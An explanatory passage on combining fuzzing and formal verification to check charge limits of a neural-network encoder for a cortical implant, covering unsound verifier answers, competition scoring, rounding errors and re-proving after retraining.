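A campaign on an encoder could work similarly. The fuzzer would look for violations around each seed image, and the verifier would try to prove a region safe where the fuzzer found none. The fuzzer could then stop testing the proven regions and test others instead. If the verifier timed out, the region would remain unproven and would deserve more tests, especially if the fuzzer had already found outputs close to the limit.

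Failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists. SobolBox, one entrant in the competition, searches for extreme outputs, and if it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one.

Verifiers can have bugs too, so the organisers include problems with known answers to catch them. Even when the verifier's code is correct, a proof may not hold on the device, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and the device rounds every number. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to a limit may count as a violation on one system and not on another. For the cortical encoder, designers could allow for rounding by proving a charge limit of 20 nC instead of 20.4 nC.

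A proof also applies to only one set of weights, so the designers have to repeat it whenever they retrain the encoder. They can save time by first rerunning the violations recorded in earlier campaigns, because if any of them still breaks a limit, that limit can't be proved for the region containing it.
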